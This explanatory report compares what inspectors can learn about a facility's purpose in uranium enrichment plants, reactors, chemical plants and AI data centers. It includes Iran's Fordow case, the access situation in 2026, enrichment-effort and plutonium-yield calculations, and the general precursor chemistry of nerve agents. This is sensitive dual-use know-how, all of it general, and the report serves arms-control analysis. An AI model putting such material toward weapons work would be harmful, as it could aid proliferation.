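# Why physical inspection reveals a facility's purpose in nuclear and chemical plants but not in data centers

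## What an on-site inspector is asked to establish

On-site inspection is a way of checking that a state or company keeps to an international agreement. Outside inspectors enter a facility, examine it, take measurements and compare the results with what the owner has reported. In the civilian industries closest to weapons of mass destruction, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants. In the 2020s researchers began to study whether inspectors could do something similar in data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies develop and run artificial intelligence (AI). The answer depends largely on how well inspectors can tell from the equipment what the owner is using it for.

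In a uranium enrichment plant, an IAEA inspector walks between rows of gas centrifuges, which are tall spinning cylinders. Pipes connect them into a cascade, a series of stages that each enrich the uranium a little further. The inspector checks the tamper-revealing seals on the machines, a routine job that Georgia Tech describes. She also compares the pipework with the state's drawings and wipes surfaces to pick up traces of uranium. By the end of the visit, she can tell that the hall enriches uranium and whether its layout matches the drawings. Laboratory analysis of the wipes may later show whether the hall has held highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) that the state never reported.

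An inspector in an AI data center can count the server racks, read the model numbers of the chips and follow the network cables. From this she can work out how many chips the hall holds and of what type, and conclude that together they could train a large AI model. She cannot tell by eye whether they are training one at that moment or answering customers' questions with a finished one, since the same machines can do either. Whether she could find out from records or instruments is disputed.

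### Three questions

Inspectors at any site have to establish what is there, what it could do, and what it is doing. The first is an inventory, such as a number of centrifuges, a weight of uranium or a count of chips. The second is capability, the most that the equipment could produce in a given time. The third is purpose, meaning what the operator is using the facility for now or has used it for since the last visit.

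An inspector can have a correct inventory of a facility and a correct estimate of its capability and still not know its purpose. In one example of misuse from the IAEA's safeguards glossary, an operator places undeclared uranium targets in a reactor under inspection, irradiates them to make plutonium, and removes them. The reactor's location and power still match what the state declared, even though its use has changed.

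All three questions concern a site that the inspector already knows about. Finding secret sites is a different task and has historically been harder. Baker (2023) found in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an early version of the nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on facilities that states had reported, repeatedly missed unreported ones.

### Terms

An inspection normally starts from a declaration, the operator's or state's own account of a facility and its use. The inspector looks for anything that contradicts that account, much as a customs officer checks a suitcase against the traveler's form. This is a narrower job than working out what a building is for without a declaration.

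An inspector might find a signature that contradicts the facility's declared purpose. A signature is a physical trace or feature that one use of a facility produces and another does not. For example, frying fish every day leaves grease in a kitchen's extractor hood, but making only salads does not.

Signatures matter most for dual-use technology, which has both a permitted and a prohibited use, often a civilian and a military one. Ammonium nitrate, for example, can be used in fertilizer or in a bomb. Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, so the label alone separates few cases. Technologies differ more in their distinguishability, which is how easily an observer can tell the permitted use from the prohibited one. A marked taxi is easy to tell from a family car, but a family car used for paid rides booked through an app looks like any other family car.

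Conversion time is the time an owner needs to turn a permitted facility or material to a prohibited use. The IAEA defines it more narrowly as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. Its estimates range from 7–10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form to 3–12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%. The agency assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and it excludes the time for transport and final assembly. It uses these estimates to decide how quickly its inspectors must be able to detect missing material.

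### A nuclear inspection

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, and the IAEA checks the state's reports against what is in the plants. The IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens the central part of a visit to a bank audit. The inspector compares the plant's books with the state's reports, then confirms that the material is present by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory for exact analysis. This process, called material accountancy, measures what enters, stays in and leaves a plant to show that nothing is missing. The inspector also compares the building and equipment with the design information the state submitted, and may take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared activities. Seals, cameras and detectors left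 in the plant give the agency continuity of knowledge, meaning unbroken assurance that nothing changed between inspections. Almost 300 unattended systems help to maintain it.

Under the IAEA's standard criteria, inspectors should be able to conclude that no significant quantity of nuclear material has left a plant over an accounting period, and that nobody has secretly produced or separated weapons-usable material there. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium that is 8 kilograms, and for highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency calls the result credible assurance and accepts that absolute assurance is impossible.

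### A chemical inspection

The OPCW works under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons but lets states make and use toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine. The convention sorts these chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use, Schedule 2 chemicals have limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals are used by industry in large quantities. Plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals are also open to inspection, because their equipment could make toxic ones.

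The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains how an inspection proceeds. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice. The team usually has two to four members and may stay for up to 96 hours. The inspectors arrive knowing little about the site, so the company first briefs them for no more than three hours. After a tour, they inspect the production plants, control rooms, laboratories, warehouses and waste treatment works, and often the first-aid rooms. They then use production logs, invoices and stock records to draw up a mass balance, which compares what the site made, bought and imported with what it used, sold, exported and lost. They occasionally take chemical samples. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records five OPCW inspections in the United Kingdom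 in 2025, three of them at industrial sites. Inspectors took samples at one of those three.

The visit ends with a written report of findings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, written for American companies, says that inspections are not graded pass or fail. The inspectors try to establish that the declaration is consistent, that the site has no undeclared scheduled chemicals, and that nobody is diverting the declared ones. If missing records prevent a mass balance, or the site denies them the access they need to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals, they record an "uncertainty". According to the UK government, this is very rare and suggests to every other member state that the country may be in breach.

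### Inside an AI data center

The basic working part of an AI data center is the accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which cost $25,000 to $40,000 each, according to Fortune. Google's equivalent is the tensor processing unit (TPU). A server is a computer that holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and some storage, and a rack is a cabinet of servers. Switches and fiber-optic cable link the racks into a cluster, whose network is fast enough for many accelerators to work on one task. OpenAI says its data center in Abilene, Texas, has enough fiber to circle the Earth 16 times. Separate storage systems hold saved copies of a model and the data that goes into it.

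Everything else in the building keeps the electronics powered and cool. A whole facility, including lighting, cooling and electrical losses, typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as its GPUs, servers and network switches alone, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. A site that draws one gigawatt uses as much electricity as around a million American homes. Chips turn nearly all of their power into heat, so large sites need rows of chillers or cooling towers, which are hard to hide. Epoch AI measures this cooling equipment in satellite photographs to estimate a site's total power and, from that, its computing capacity. An outsider can therefore estimate roughly what a site could do without entering it.

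The record for power capacity at a single data center site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (September 2026). The Abilene data center will occupy a plot larger than 450 soccer fields and have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

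This hardware runs a model, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a program combines with an input to produce an output. Training is computing that changes the weights. In the simplest case, software compares the model's output with an example from the training data, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running a model with its weights fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question. Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts are inference, so a reinforcement learning run includes both inference and training.

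### Three rules an inspector might check

Proposals for AI agreements contain several rules that an inspector could be asked to check. One is a cap on the size of a training run, which is all the computing that goes into training one model. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes such a cap in terms of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations that a chip performs. The largest models of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, a cluster might have 100,000 accelerators, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ in 250,000 seconds, a little under three days. An inspector who has counted the chips knows that this cluster could break a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. To establish whether it has done so, the inspector would also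 need to know what the operator ran, for how long, and whether part of the run took place at another site.

A pause on training would be a simpler rule to state. Operators could keep serving customers with their existing models, but nobody could change a large model's weights until the pause ended. The inspector would have to establish that a working cluster was doing only inference. Baker gives the example of a conditional pause, under which developers would have to stop training a model once its skill at cyberattack reached a set level on an objective test.

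A duty to declare use would require the operator to report what each cluster had been doing, for example how many chip-hours went to training and how many to inference, but would not by itself prohibit any use. The inspector would check that the report was true and complete. This is the closest of the three to what the IAEA and the OPCW do now.

Whether a facility complies with any of the three rules depends on what it is doing, whereas a limit on the size of data centers, which Wasil and colleagues also discuss, would apply to what it could do. Their list of things for a data center inspector to examine covers both kinds of rule. It includes the chips' identification numbers, signs of tampering, the site's total computing power, activity logs from the chips and records of large training runs.

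No treaty in force gives inspectors any of these tasks. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers a more modest step, a confidential list of all the hardware in a data center, modeled on the nuclear material inventories that states send to the IAEA. The paper rates the feasibility of this step as low for now because it would need an international body with the power to make companies report.

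## The case that a nuclear plant shows what it is for

Enrichment plants and reactors change material in different ways depending on whether the goal is a bomb or electricity. A bomb needs uranium with a far higher share of uranium-235 than power reactors use, or plutonium, preferably from fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor. To get either one, an operator has to arrange or run the equipment in a particular way, and a laboratory can measure the composition of the resulting material. In its strongest form, the claim is that an inspector who can examine a plant's layout, material and surface traces can determine what the plant has been used for.

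The record of inspections gives this some support. Baker reviewed the strongest form of the IAEA's system, in which a state also agrees to an Additional Protocol that gives the agency more information and access to more places. As of 2023, that system had no known major failures. But it also relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, so its record does not show how much an inspector can learn from the plant itself, which depends on the physics.

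### How a cascade enriches uranium

Natural uranium is 0.711% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors burn fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90%. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so centrifuge plants separate them by weight. The operator converts the uranium into uranium hexafluoride gas and feeds it into a centrifuge, whose rotor spins tens of thousands of times a minute. Molecules containing uranium-238 are about 1% heavier and crowd toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One tube draws off the richer gas and another the poorer gas.

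A single machine raises the concentration only a little, so the operator connects many of them in a cascade. The machines in each stage process the same gas in parallel. Each stage sends its richer gas forward to the next stage and its poorer gas back to the previous one. Fresh uranium, called the feed, enters partway along the cascade. Enriched uranium, the product, leaves at one end, and depleted uranium, the tails, leaves at the other.

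The number of stages in a cascade depends on how highly the operator wants to enrich the uranium. Each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by roughly the same factor. That ratio is 0.0072 in natural uranium, 0.047 in reactor fuel enriched to 4.5% and 9 in bomb uranium enriched to 90%. Starting from natural uranium, a fuel cascade therefore has to multiply the ratio by about 6.6, and a bomb cascade by about 1,260. If each stage multiplies the ratio by 1.2, the fuel cascade needs about 10 stages beyond the feed point (ln 6.6 / ln 1.2) and the bomb cascade needs about 39. Better centrifuges reduce both numbers, but the bomb cascade always needs nearly four times as many stages.

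The two cascades also differ in shape. It takes about 10 kilograms of natural uranium to make one kilogram at 4.5%, but 218 kilograms to make one kilogram at 90%. A bomb cascade is long and tapers to a few machines, because very little gas reaches its last stages. A fuel plant needs many short cascades that all do the same job. For example, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that in February 2023 Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz was feeding natural uranium into 50 cascades, each producing uranium enriched up to 5%.

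An inspector in a fuel plant looks for pipes that carry the product of one cascade into the feed line of another, since a single cascade is enough to reach 4.5% enrichment. Container size is also a clue, because a large cylinder full of highly enriched uranium could start a chain reaction by itself. The standard cylinder for fuel-grade uranium hexafluoride holds more than two tonnes, but operators have to collect highly enriched gas in narrow vessels that hold a few tens of kilograms at most.

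### Measuring the effort

Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The measure takes account of both the amount of uranium and how far the plant separates the isotopes. It starts from a value function:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235 in a batch of uranium. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The work equals the value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the stream that enters:

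SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, w and f are their fractions of uranium-235. No uranium disappears, so F = P + W. Combining this with the same balance for uranium-235 gives F/P = (p − w)/(f − w).

Suppose an operator wants one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235, starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3% in the tails. The feed is (0.90 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms, and the tails are about 217 kilograms. The value function gives 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass and subtracting the feed from the product and tails gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 separative work units (SWU).

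The same formula shows how much of that work the operator has already done at each level along the way. These figures assume 0.3% tails at every step:

| Uranium-235 | Kilograms needed to make 1 kg at 90% | SWU already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 | 0 | 0% |
| 4.5% | 21.4 | 133 | 69% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 174 | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 188 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 193 | 100% |

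The operator has done about 69% of the work by the time the uranium reaches 4.5%, the level used in ordinary reactor fuel. Most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238, and at 4.5% the plant has already discarded 197 of the original 218 kilograms.

The IAEA's rough measure of the material needed for one bomb, called a significant quantity, is about 28 kilograms for uranium enriched to 90%. Making that much takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) starting from natural uranium, but only about 1,700 starting from uranium already enriched to 4.5%. A plant that does 5,000 SWU a year would need about thirteen months with natural uranium and about four months with the 4.5% uranium.

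The size of a plant is a weaker clue to its purpose. A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5% a year, which takes about 125,000 SWU to produce. The IAEA's May 2023 report gives Iran's estimate that Natanz had made 1,219 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 5% in the previous three months. That contains about 820 kilograms of uranium, so the plant was making around 3.3 tonnes a year, a sixth of what one large reactor needs. If all of it was at 4.5%, the plant was doing about 21,000 SWU of work a year, enough to make nearly four significant quantities of bomb uranium. A plant of that size would suit a small weapons program better than a power station. But a country starting a fuel industry might also build a small plant first, and a plant large enough to supply one power reactor could make more than twenty significant quantities a year.

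### The refeeding objection

The main objection to inferring a plant's purpose from its cascades is that an operator can enrich uranium further by feeding the product back in, without building a 39-stage cascade or modifying any centrifuges. If each pass through a short fuel cascade raises the isotope ratio by a factor of 6.6, natural uranium comes out at 4.5%. A second pass brings it to about 24%, a third to 67% and a fourth to 93%. In practice the figures would vary, because a cascade works less efficiently on feed it was not designed for.

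At Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, Iran used its two cascades of IR-6 centrifuges, an advanced Iranian model, to make uranium enriched up to 5% and up to 20%. In November 2022 it connected the same two cascades, which had only 332 centrifuges between them, fed them 5% uranium and began to produce 60% uranium. At a pilot plant at Natanz, Iran ran a similar pair and sent some of their tails, which still held a useful amount of uranium-235, to another line that enriched them back up to 5%.

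The objection is right that an inspector who looked at one Fordow centrifuge in 2021 and again in 2023 could not have told from the machine that its product had changed. But a sample of the gas could have shown the change, because uranium enriched to 60% contains a larger share of uranium-235 than uranium enriched to 5%, whatever equipment produced it. The gas is much stronger evidence than the shape of a cascade, since an operator cannot make highly enriched uranium without having some of it somewhere in the plant.

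To measure the enrichment level of uranium, inspectors can send gas from a product cylinder to a laboratory or attach an enrichment monitor to a pipe. The monitor counts gamma rays from uranium-235 and uses the pressure and temperature of the gas to calculate the total amount of uranium. It combines these to measure the enrichment level continuously. The IAEA had such a monitor at Natanz until June 2022, when Iran asked the agency to remove it along with 27 cameras.

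Inspectors can also use the piping to check a plant's purpose. In design information verification, they compare the plant with a questionnaire in which the state has described its layout, equipment and operation. They return throughout the plant's life, and the state must report changes before making them.

Inspection is easier when it begins early, while pipes are visible and walls are open. Under the original rule, states normally sent a new plant's design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the state decides to build or authorizes construction. Iran stopped applying the modified rule in February 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement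 that does not follow the rule.

An operator could still try to enrich undeclared uranium between visits and take it away. He would have to rearrange the pipes, restore them before the next visit, and keep the secret product away from every sampling point. Whether inspectors come often enough to make this impractical is a separate question, which also arises in data centers.

By measuring the gas, an inspector can learn how a state is using the plant, but not what the state wants the product for. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, and Iran declared its 60% production. In February 2023 Iran had 87.5 kilograms of 60% uranium in the form of gas. It had put 1.6 kilograms into targets that it irradiated in a research reactor in Tehran, an ordinary civilian use. A stock more than fifty times that amount is hard to explain by that use, though it does not prove that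 Iran had decided to build a bomb.

### What a reactor's design shows

Plutonium, the other material used in bombs, forms inside reactor fuel. An atom of uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and turns into plutonium-239 over the next few days. Every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, but designs differ in how much they make, how good it is for a weapon and how easily the operator can take it out.

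A reactor's moderator slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor moderated by it needs enriched uranium. Graphite and heavy water, which is made with a heavier isotope of hydrogen, absorb very few. A reactor that uses either can run on natural uranium, so a state can make plutonium without an enrichment plant. Uranium-238 also absorbs more of the neutrons, turning it into plutonium, so the reactor makes more plutonium for the same amount of heat.

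A reactor's thermal power (the heat it produces) determines roughly how much plutonium it can make. Splitting one gram of uranium or plutonium releases roughly one megawatt-day of heat, and a heavy-water reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium in the process. A 40-megawatt reactor of this type that runs for 75% of the year produces 40 × 365 × 0.75, or 10,950, megawatt-days of heat and about 9.9 kilograms of plutonium. The estimate falls to 7.9 kilograms if the reactor runs for 60% of the year and rises to 11.8 kilograms at 90%. The IAEA's significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, is 8 kilograms. The reactor therefore makes about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year but far too little heat for a commercial power station. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a 40-megawatt heavy-water research reactor.

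The quality of the plutonium depends on burn-up, the energy that each tonne of fuel has released. As fuel stays in the reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons that can start a bomb's chain reaction too early and spoil the explosion. Weapons-grade plutonium contains less than about 7% plutonium-240. To stay below that level in a natural-uranium reactor, an operator would remove the fuel at around 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne. A company that sells electricity leaves fuel in an ordinary-water reactor until it reaches about 50,000, because unloading it early wastes money. An inspector who finds fuel coming out after a small fraction of its useful life has reason to ask why. She can check the declared burn-up by measuring the fuel's gamma rays, because the ratio of two cesium isotopes changes as the fuel burns.

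How a reactor is refueled determines how easily its operator could remove fuel early. To refuel an ordinary-water power reactor, usually every one to two years, the operator has to shut it down, let it cool and lift the lid off the vessel with a crane. Inspectors can seal the lid and watch the crane. Operators of many heavy-water power reactors, and some graphite ones, can change fuel while the reactor is running, so a quick removal is harder to notice and more monitoring is needed.

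Iran's reactor at Arak shows how much such features mattered to negotiators. Iran designed it as a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor running on natural uranium. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran removed the reactor vessel, made the vessel unusable and agreed to a new design with half the power and enriched fuel. Halving the power halves the plutonium, and enriched fuel reduces it further because uranium-238 absorbs fewer of the neutrons. IAEA inspectors could check Iran's compliance before the reactor had ever run. On May 17, 2023, they verified on site that Iran was not building the original design and that no reactor vessel was present. Three days later they verified that Iran had not made fuel for the original design.

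Reactors give less clear evidence of their purpose than enriched gas does. A large power reactor makes around 250 kilograms of plutonium a year, far more than the original Arak design would have made. It looks civilian because the plutonium is of poor quality and the fuel is difficult to remove early. But plutonium of that quality can also explode, and the IAEA applies its 8-kilogram figure to plutonium of almost any isotopic mix. The operator would still have to dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium by remote control behind thick shielding, because spent fuel is intensely radioactive. A reactor's design therefore shows how well it suits a weapons program, but inspectors have to follow the fuel to find out whether anyone is using it for one.

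### Traces on the surfaces

Operators can move containers and reconnect pipes before an inspector arrives, but removing uranium dust is much harder. When a worker connects or disconnects a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride, a little gas may escape. The gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles, many of them a micrometer across or smaller, which settle on floors, pipes and clothing. Each particle has the same mix of uranium isotopes as the gas it came from.

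To collect these particles by swipe sampling, an inspector puts on clean gloves, takes a square of cotton cloth from a sealed kit and wipes a surface. She seals the cloth in bags, and the agency sends it to a laboratory under a code that hides where it came from. The laboratory can dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average composition, or search for uranium particles and measure them one at a time. In one common method, an instrument fires a beam of ions at a particle to knock atoms loose, then sorts those atoms by weight. A particle one micrometer wide holds several billion uranium atoms, which is enough for this measurement.

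Measuring particles individually matters because an average can hide a rare one. If a cloth picks up 999 particles at 5% enrichment and one equally large particle at 84%, the average is only 5.08%, which would not seem strange to a laboratory. Measuring the particles separately can reveal the one at 84%, which no process that makes only 5% uranium could have produced.

To hide that a plant has made highly enriched uranium, its operator would have to remove every particle of it, because an inspector needs to find only one. The particles lodge in cracks, screw threads and ventilation ducts, and scrubbing may just spread them around. Replacing floors or repainting walls attracts attention. In 2003 Iran renovated a workshop in Tehran before it let the IAEA take samples there, but the agency still found particles of highly enriched uranium. Traces can also expose work at places that a state never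 declared. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) describes the agency's inquiries into three undeclared locations where it had found man-made uranium particles.

However, inspectors cannot tell from a particle how much uranium was present or who enriched it, and a particle usually contains too little material for a laboratory to date. Iran said the particles in the Tehran workshop had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 the IAEA concluded that the evidence on balance supported this for most of the highly enriched particles found in Iran. Swipe samples are therefore very good at revealing that a declaration is incomplete, but inspectors need other evidence to find out what happened.

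### Fordow in January 2023

Events at Fordow in early 2023 tested all of these methods at a working plant. In November 2022 Iran told the IAEA how it would connect its two IR-6 cascades to make uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors confirmed the arrangement two days later. The agency then began to inspect the plant more often. Some inspections were unannounced, meaning Iran could get as little as two hours' notice.

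On January 21, 2023, during an unannounced inspection, IAEA inspectors found the cascades connected substantially differently from the declared design. The feed was still uranium enriched to 5%, and the declared product was still enriched to 60%. But the final product now came from the other cascade of the pair, which had modified pipework that made it easier to reconfigure. Iran later told the agency that it had made the switch on January 16, after an unannounced inspection that day, so the new arrangement had been running for up to five days.

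The IAEA told Iran on January 23 that failing to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45 of its safeguards agreement. On January 25 Iran supplied a new description of the plant, and inspectors checked it on site.

On January 22, inspectors took environmental samples at the point where the operator draws off product for testing. The laboratory found particles containing up to 83.7% uranium-235. Iran had declared enrichment of no more than 60%, so the agency asked for an explanation. Iran answered in a letter of February 20 that "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels may have occurred" when it started the process in November or while replacing a feed cylinder.

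Exceeding the target by accident was physically possible. If an operator draws off product more slowly than planned, the gas near the end of the cascade becomes more enriched than intended, and a small amount could exceed the target. But an operator who had deliberately tested a higher level might give the same explanation. Inspectors could not tell from the particles which had happened, because the particles would look the same in both cases.

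The inspectors therefore took samples on February 26 from the cylinder that had collected the plant's 60% product since production began in November. Its contents were enriched to no more than 60%, so Iran was unlikely to have collected much 84% uranium there, although a small amount would not have noticeably raised the average. The agency also compared Iran's operating data with its own measurements.

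On March 30 the IAEA told Iran that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium enriched above 60%. But the agency said it needed to complete the next annual check of the plant's whole inventory before it could confirm that nobody had diverted material. Inspectors did this check in late April and early May, and were still evaluating the results at the end of May.

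The case supports the claim that inspectors can tell how a state is using an enrichment plant. They noticed an undeclared change within days by comparing pipes with a description, and a few specks of dust showed a level of enrichment that Iran had not declared. In its report of February 28, 2023, the IAEA presented the episode as proof that it could detect such changes in good time.

But the case also shows how much the inspectors depended on things other than the equipment. They needed frequent access, a laboratory, a full count of the uranium and a declaration precise enough for Iran to contradict. Even with all of these, they could say only that Iran's account of the 84% particles fitted the evidence. They could not establish whether the operators had meant to make them.

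### Access in Iran at the end of 2026

Inspectors can use most of these methods only if the state lets them in. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed several of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by that November. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, and the agency stopped its work in the country for a second time.

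The IAEA has since returned to only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. Inspectors went there on June 1–3, 2026, and again on September 12–15. The September dates come from a confidential IAEA report described in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). In November, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that it had inspected no Iranian site other than Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

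The IAEA cannot enter any of Iran's four declared enrichment plants, including Fordow. Iran declared the fourth, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

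The agency also does not know what has happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. It estimates that on June 13, 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It has since lost continuity of knowledge of the stock and cannot state its size, composition or whereabouts. In early 2026 it saw in satellite pictures that vehicles were regularly moving around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but it could not tell from the pictures what, if anything, the vehicles were carrying.

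Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, and that it would resume its obligations once conditions allowed. Two months earlier, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) had told the agency's board on behalf of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States that there was no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out of the damaged facilities.

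If the inspectors return, they should still find some evidence by measuring any uranium that Iran shows them and taking swipes from surviving surfaces. Finding out how many centrifuges Iran has made would be harder. Iran stopped letting the IAEA see its monitoring data on centrifuge production in February 2021 and had the cameras removed in June 2022. In 2023 the agency warned that it could no longer rule out that Iran had made many more centrifuges than it knew about. Making centrifuge parts does not require uranium, so there may be no uranium particles in the workshops to show how many they have made.

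## The case that a chemical weapons plant shows what it is for

Inspectors in a chemical plant have no single measurement comparable to uranium's enrichment level. The industry makes thousands of products, often with the same kinds of pumps, pipes and vessels. The case that inspectors can tell a weapons plant from an ordinary one rests on the agents themselves. They are far more poisonous than most industrial products, and some are made with very corrosive ingredients, so a careful operator builds the plant differently. They are also distinct molecules with almost no civilian use, so an operator will struggle to explain having one on site.

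### Equipment for toxic agents

Nerve agents such as sarin and VX stop the body from switching off the signals that nerves send to muscles. Blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin, eyes and lungs. Mustard is very simple to make, according to *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. Nerve agents are harder to make because some steps involve highly corrosive or reactive materials.

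Corrosive chemicals eat through ordinary steel, so an operator may line vessels with glass or buy ones made of resistant metals. American officials told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1989 (*Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task*) that making sarin dissolves even glass-lined pipes. They therefore regarded imports of high-nickel alloys as a sign that a country was interested in sarin.

According to the same article, chemical weapons are 10 to 1,000 times as toxic as pesticides. To keep workers alive, an operator may enclose the process, fit pumps with double or triple seals, filter the air that leaves the building and issue heavy protective suits. The waste is also dangerous and may need its own incinerator.

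Finally, an army needs the agent inside shells, bombs or warheads. A medicine factory has no use for a line that fills munitions or for machine tools that make shell casings. A weapons plant may also lack things that a commercial plant needs, such as a supply of steel drums for shipping its product.

These features are common in weapons plants but not essential. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a sophisticated plant making militarily significant amounts of one class of nerve agent would cost $30–50 million, and that leaving out modern waste handling might halve the cost. A government that cared little about the safety of workers or people nearby could also omit special ventilation and use ordinary pipes, replacing them as they corroded. Heavy safety equipment therefore suggests a toxic product, but its absence does not rule out weapons production.

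### The precursors of a nerve agent

Sarin is made from phosphorus compounds, fluorine compounds and alcohols, all of which industry uses in bulk. Phosphorus compounds go into pesticides and flame retardants, fluorine compounds into refrigerants and plastics, and alcohols into solvents.

Sarin has an unusual chemical bond between phosphorus and a methyl group, which is a carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms. In most phosphorus-based pesticides, an oxygen or sulfur atom sits between the phosphorus and the nearest carbon. The Office of Technology Assessment describes the process that creates the direct bond as somewhat difficult and unusual in civilian industry. Apart from some flame retardants, few commercial products need a precursor that contains this bond.

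The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules follow this chemistry. Schedule 2 covers most chemicals with the methyl–phosphorus bond. Schedule 1 covers the agents themselves and precursors that a producer would use in the "final single technological stage" of making them. Finding one of these precursors in a plant whose operator says it makes medicines gives an inspector much stronger grounds for suspicion than finding a nickel-alloy vessel.

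The evidence is weaker for mustard gas. One of its main precursors is also used in inks and dyes, so an inspector who finds the chemical has to ask how much of it the plant bought and where it went.

### Checking the declaration

An operator that handles Schedule 2 chemicals must declare whether each plant is dedicated to them or multipurpose, according to India's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. Inspectors compare this declaration with the plant's equipment. They also look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals at every industrial site they visit.

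The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists 14 possible indicators of a chemical weapons plant, to help American companies show that they have none of them. They include armed guards, decontamination equipment, blast protection, the metals in the process equipment, and a clinic prepared to treat exposure to Schedule 1 chemicals. Only one, the presence of precursors, is about the chemicals themselves. The bureau adds that plants have legitimate reasons for many of the others, which are often routine or compulsory in the United States. A well-run American pesticide plant could therefore show several of them.

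The mass balance is a more exact test. For a Schedule 2 chemical that a plant produces, the bureau suggests this form:

opening stock + amount produced = transfers + closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 12 tonnes of a chemical, makes 300 and ships 290. It should have 22 tonnes left. If the tanks contain only 20, the company has to explain the other two, perhaps as waste or as residue left in drums. Inspectors can ask for batch records to check the explanation.

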